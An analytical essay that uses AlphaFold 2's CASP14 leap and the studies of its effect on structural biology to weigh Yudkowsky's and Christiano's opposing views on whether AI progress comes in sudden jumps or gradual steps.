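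AlphaFold 2 is one of his examples, along with the first aeroplane, AlphaGo, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He points out that it shocked the field even after AlphaFold 1 had done so, and says that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many ideas. He thinks it refuted the economist Robin Hanson's view that progress is smooth, under which somebody else would have built a system 90% as good first.

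It's less clear that Christiano failed to foresee anything. He had made no forecast about protein structure, and he said in the exchange that he did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem. Forecasters on Metaculus had thought a breakthrough was likely by 2031.

Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaFold 2 either. He had said since 2008 that a superintelligent AI could solve protein folding, and he notes that AlphaFold 2 did it at a far lower level of intelligence. That partly supports Christiano, who expects limited systems to do important things well before anyone builds a superintelligent one.

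### The argument from AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky gives the example only a few lines. To get from it to sudden leads in AI generally, the argument needs five premises:

1. One team moved far ahead of everyone else on a problem that many people had long tried to solve.
2. Most experts did not expect this, although they had seen the team's previous system.
3. The lead came mainly from knowing how to combine many ideas, not from resources that rivals could never have had.
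4. A team could get ahead in the same way on general-purpose AI.
5. Its technical lead would bring an equally large jump in what it could do in the world.

The CASP14 results support the claim that AlphaFold 2 had a large lead. The runner-up, Baker's group, had an average TM-score of 0.74, which is 81% of AlphaFold 2's 0.91, and no other group reached 90%.

The size of the advance did surprise people, though Hill and Stein note that people may well have expected DeepMind to win. The claim about combining ideas is plausible, but nobody can separate the effect of that skill from the effects of DeepMind's engineers and computing power.

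Most of the disagreement is over the other two premises, which are about the future. A gradualist can accept everything that happened at CASP14 and still deny that general-purpose AI will develop under similar conditions or that a high score brings a comparable amount of power.

### Were too few people working on it?

Christiano expects jumps in fields where people have spent little. He attributes AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory taking up work that individual programmers had been doing. He argues that as more money goes into a field, people find the easy improvements and it becomes harder for anyone to pull far ahead.

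Protein structure prediction fits this only in part. AlQuraishi estimated that a few hundred academics worked on it, and drug companies seem to have mostly stayed out. If there were 300 academics, they put in 600 person-years between CASP13 and CASP14, far more than the roughly 40 put in by DeepMind's team of about 20. But an academic project with one postdoc had only two person-years of work, so DeepMind's single coordinated project was about 20 times as large as a typical rival.

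Whether the problem was neglected therefore depends on what one counts as part of the field. A commenter on the 2021 discussions made a general objection to Christiano's view, that after any surprise a gradualist can define the field so narrowly that few people were in it. The claim of neglect is useful for forecasting only if someone can define the field in advance.

Christiano has a better explanation for this case. He says that outsiders can see a sudden jump when a private project does something like 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, while insiders see steady progress. DeepMind worked in private for two years after its first end-to-end prototype. CASP measured only the total improvement between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which was 30 or so GDT points. If the 18 gains in Jumper's baseball comparison produced that improvement, each added less than two points on average.

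If the laboratory had published a score every month, the scores would probably have shown a steep and uneven climb, including the long period when the team's results got worse. In that sense the technology improved gradually. But people outside the laboratory could not see this progress, so to a rival or a government, two years of it would look the same as a jump.

Yudkowsky also doubts that more money would prevent surprises. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could find out but few know. People in a field can spend heavily on the popular approach while a small team finds a better one nearby, as the Wright brothers did when many others were spending on transport.

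The leading academic groups at CASP14 are an example of this, since they had kept to AlphaFold 1's two-stage method. Spending more on the old method would probably have narrowed the gap less than trying a new one. But with more money in the field, more groups could have afforded to try both.

### Did AlphaFold 1 give enough warning?

Christiano argues that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, so people can track the performance of both and see the crossover coming. AlphaFold 2's end-to-end approach did start out worse, in RGN and NEMO. But nobody could have drawn a useful trend from those two systems, because the approach's next major result was AlphaFold 2.

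AlphaFold 1 gave a clearer warning, showing two years in advance that DeepMind was serious about the problem and could win. But even AlQuraishi, who had projected AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy for 2022, doubted that the pace would last. Most experts reasonably discounted the warning, so it gave people little time to prepare.

The groups that did respond to the first AlphaFold caught up with it within two years, but not with AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind was building during that time.

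Yudkowsky had already answered this reply in the exchange, agreeing that AlphaFold 1 foreshadowed its successor but saying that only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure. Hill and Stein likewise write that people did not consider AlphaFold 1 good enough to replace experiments.

RoseTTAFold, however, was clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2 and still helped crystallographers solve structures. So a less accurate system could be useful to some biologists, as Christiano's argument requires. But RoseTTAFold came after AlphaFold 2 and drew on it.

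### Was the jump only on a narrow measure?

In a later discussion, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra explained Christiano's view using early aircraft. Christiano expects smooth progress on things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. A sudden record for flight altitude would not count against his view, because hardly anyone was competing for it.

CASP scores are harder to dismiss in this way. Dozens of groups had tried to raise them for 26 years, and careers depended on the results. But the scores had no direct link to money. Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2's economic value was fairly small and said he would be surprised only if research produced something worth far more than it cost. Even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it went well.

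AlphaFold 2 is famous for being a surprise, but AI Impacts considers large technological discontinuities rare in general. In the debate that followed the 2021 exchange, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that about 24% of technologies had one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought a rate as low as 5% might be reasonable for AI.

Suppose a gradualist expects a jump in 5% of fields and someone who expects abrupt progress puts the rate at 24%. If they agree to look at one field chosen at random and find a jump, the evidence favours the higher rate by 24 to 5, or nearly five to one. If they instead search 20 fields and report the most surprising one, the chance of finding at least one jump is

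1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% at the lower rate, and 1 − 0.76²⁰ ≈ 99.6% at the higher one.

The evidence now favours the higher rate by only about 1.6 to one. Treating AlphaFold 2 as a large discontinuity biases this calculation in Yudkowsky's favour. The most defensible estimate of the jump is four to six years of progress at the earlier rate, which is too small to count even as a substantial discontinuity.

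### Does catching up settle it?

Another possible reply is that other groups retrained AlphaFold 2 within about a year of its publication in 2021, and DeepMind's lead on single proteins disappeared. Christiano did not make this reply in the exchange because most of the catching up had yet to happen.

This shows that a large lead can be temporary, but not that every large lead will be. Rivals could work from DeepMind's full description of its method, whereas Isomorphic Labs has kept IsoDDE's method mostly secret, and nobody is known to have matched IsoDDE.

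It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because his argument does not require the lead to last. In his scenario, a developer could do something irreversible within months or even days. He is mainly concerned with how much a leader can do before others catch up, so the relevant evidence is what changed in biology after AlphaFold 2 and what DeepMind gained from being first.

### Did biology jump as well?

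CASP scores rose in one step. Three recent studies tested whether the work that depends on protein structures did the same.

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the PDB from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and SARS-CoV-2 proteins. The rate of deposits hardly changed after DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021, and leading journals published papers on new structures about as often as before. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. They also did not move noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly.

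AlphaFold 2 made crystallographers' experiments easier, but they still had to do them. It could now supply a model from which to estimate the phases needed to solve a structure. Among proteins with no recognisable relative in the PDB, the share solved using phases from a model rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, looked at which proteins laboratories chose. They calculated the coverage of 530,495 proteins, meaning the share of each one that AlphaFold 2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100. They then compared how deposits changed after 2021 for proteins with high and low coverage. To isolate AlphaFold 2's effect, they controlled for seven other characteristics of each protein, including its length, the size of its family, and how much research it had attracted before 2017.

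They found that deposits rose by 41% for a fully covered protein relative to one with no coverage. Average coverage is 87%, so few proteins have none, and the 41% figure compares a common case with a very rare one. The difference between the quarter of proteins with the highest coverage and the quarter with the lowest was 14%.

The method removes any change that affects all proteins equally, so neither figure measures growth in the total number of structures. Laboratories could produce these results by moving their effort from some proteins to others, so a 41% rise can be consistent with Hill and Stein's almost flat total. The raw counts rose most for proteins with low coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to the spread of cryo-EM, which suits large proteins and those in cell membranes, and their method is meant to remove that effect.

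The extra work went mostly to familiar proteins. Follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%, again comparing full coverage with none, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. Structures that showed a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, while structures with a fold new to the PDB fell by 62%. Mohnen and Gans warn that AlphaFold 2 did not cause all of the move away from unsolved proteins, because part of it began earlier. When they ran their analysis as if AlphaFold 2 had come out in 2016, they still found a fall in first structures.

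The timing of AlphaFold 2's effect on laboratory work is the most useful result for the argument about gradual progress. Prediction accuracy jumped at CASP14 in 2020, but the effect on follow-up structures grew gradually. It became statistically clear only in 2023 and was still growing in 2025.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared researchers rather than proteins in *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab. They used citations to identify researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 and matched them with other structural biologists who had similar publication records. The AlphaFold 2 users deposited 45 to 49% more structures, and their structures were more likely to be unlike any already known.

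The finding on novelty seems to contradict Mohnen and Gans, but both could be right. AlphaFold 2 may help the people who use it to solve unusual proteins while leading the field as a whole to spend more time on familiar ones. The people who adopted it may also have been more adventurous or better funded to begin with, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that matching cannot rule this out. Mohnen and Gans avoid that problem because nobody chose how well AlphaFold 2 would predict each protein. But coverage depends on how many relatives a protein has, and proteins with many relatives may have attracted more work anyway.

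Hill and Stein also looked at papers on what proteins do and how they cause disease. Papers on proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold 2 rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on proteins that had one, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Researchers can apparently use a prediction to study a protein's function without first solving its structure, so this research can spread to new proteins even while experimental work on structures concentrates on proteins that already have one.

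Hill and Stein found no such rise in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers still need to learn what these proteins do before anyone will invest in drugs that target them.

| Measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
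| Best median GDT_TS on free-modelling targets | 2020 with 2018 | About 28 points higher |
| All structures deposited (Hill and Stein) | After July 2021 with before | Almost none |
| Deposits per protein (Mohnen and Gans) | Full coverage with none | 41% higher |
| Deposits per protein (Mohnen and Gans) | Highest quarter with lowest | 14% higher |
| Structures with new folds (Mohnen and Gans) | Full coverage with none | 62% lower |
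| Deposits per researcher (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson) | AlphaFold 2 users with others | 45 to 49% higher |
| Papers on a protein's biology (Hill and Stein) | Previously unsolved with solved | 16 to 25% higher |
| Published drug-binding tests (Hill and Stein) | Previously unsolved with solved | No clear change |

Publication counts changed even less. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers linked to AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers and linked laboratories published 5.1% more. Laboratories that used it in their methods published 11.5% more.

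### How a jump disappears in an average

Suppose an index of progress in biology is the average score on 100 tasks, and each score normally rises by one point a year. One year, structure prediction rises by 28 points and the other 99 tasks by one point each. The index rises by

(99 × 1 + 28) / 100 = 1.27 points

instead of 1. Anyone who watched only the index would see a slightly good year.

The effect can be just as small when tasks follow one another. According to Hill and Stein, developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years. If a project takes 12 years and solving the structure takes one of them, an instant prediction shortens the project by about 8%. It saves no time if the structure was already known or if other work was causing the delay.

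An index can rise smoothly even when every task in it advances only in jumps. If each of the 100 tasks has a 5% chance each year of jumping by 20 points and otherwise makes no progress, then in an average year five tasks jump and the index rises by one point. If the jumps are independent, the standard deviation of that annual rise is only about 0.44 points, so the index climbs fairly steadily.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussions, makes a similar argument about technology as a whole. Thousands or millions of people contribute to it, and he thinks their ideas are spread out enough for the jumps to average out. In his view, a huge leap in AI without weaker predecessors would be an additional unlikely event.

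The averaging fails if one cause moves many tasks at once. Suppose a general-purpose system improves all 100 tasks together, again with a 5% chance of a 20-point jump each year. The average gain is still one point a year, but the index stays flat in 19 years out of 20 and rises by 20 points in the other. AlphaFold 2 could not cause such a jump in the index because it only predicts protein structures.

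The gradual response in biology fits Christiano's view, but it is weak evidence for it because Yudkowsky expected the same. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that neither version of AlphaFold had affected the world much, because regulation takes far longer than designing a vaccine or a drug. Both forecasts are consistent with the wider economy changing smoothly for now, but they differ on whether that will last.

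### What did DeepMind gain from its lead?

From November 2020 until the middle of 2021, nobody outside DeepMind could make predictions as accurate as AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind then gave up most of this advantage by publishing the system and releasing predicted structures that rivals could look up. According to Hill and Stein, it released 365,000 structures in July 2021, another 560,000 that December, and more than 200 million in total by July 2022.

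The clearest gains were scientific credit and reputation. Hill and Stein count more than 47,000 citations of the AlphaFold 2 paper, and Hassabis and Jumper won their Nobel Prize for the work. The experience probably also gave DeepMind a head start on AlphaFold 3 and helped Isomorphic Labs attract investors. The lead's financial value is unclear, because drug development is slow and DeepMind might have raised funds for it anyway.

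The lead did not let DeepMind take over structural biology or stop others from working on prediction. AlphaFold 2 also did not design its own successor. It came closest to improving itself when it learned from its own predictions during training, and DeepMind published that method too.

There is also a slower feedback loop through other laboratories. Researchers use AlphaFold 2 to choose and interpret experiments, and the new structures become training data for later systems. Mohnen and Gans argue that this loop supplies more examples of moving proteins and of proteins bound to other molecules, but fewer examples of new folds. Later systems could become better at tasks AlphaFold 2 could not do while learning less about unexplored kinds of protein. Any developer can train on these structures, so the loop does not especially favour DeepMind.

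### How far does this carry over to general-purpose AI?

Protein structure prediction had an unusually clear measure of success, but general-purpose AI has no comparable single score. Its developers have to make progress on many tasks, some of which are hard to grade, so a jump on one test may mean little for the others.

General-purpose AI also attracts far more money and many more competitors. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected that to grow much larger before AI transformed the economy. If he is right that crowded fields advance more smoothly, a lead as large as AlphaFold 2's should be harder to get. But, as Yudkowsky argues, all of that money could still go into approaches that miss an important idea. AlphaFold 2 is evidence that this can happen in a field of a few hundred academics and one or two companies, but we can't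 infer from it how often it happens when the rewards are thousands of times larger.

But AlphaFold 2 is also a poor guide because the effects of a general-purpose system might spread much faster. AlphaFold 2's effects were slow partly because people still had to do everything that comes after a prediction, from growing crystals to testing drugs. A general-purpose system could take over some of those steps too. Trials on patients and the approval of new drugs would still take time.

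DeepMind also chose to publish. A company that believed its lead was worth much more might keep both its method and its results secret, and others would then have no description to copy and no warning like AlphaFold 1.

The largest difference between AlphaFold 2 and a general-purpose system is that a general-purpose system can do AI research. Christiano thinks this will speed up progress in stages, with systems that help a little coming years before systems that help a lot. Yudkowsky thinks the step from helping a little to helping a lot could be very short, as in the nuclear pile. AlphaFold 2 can't help decide between these views, because better predictions of protein structure don't make the next AI system easier to build.
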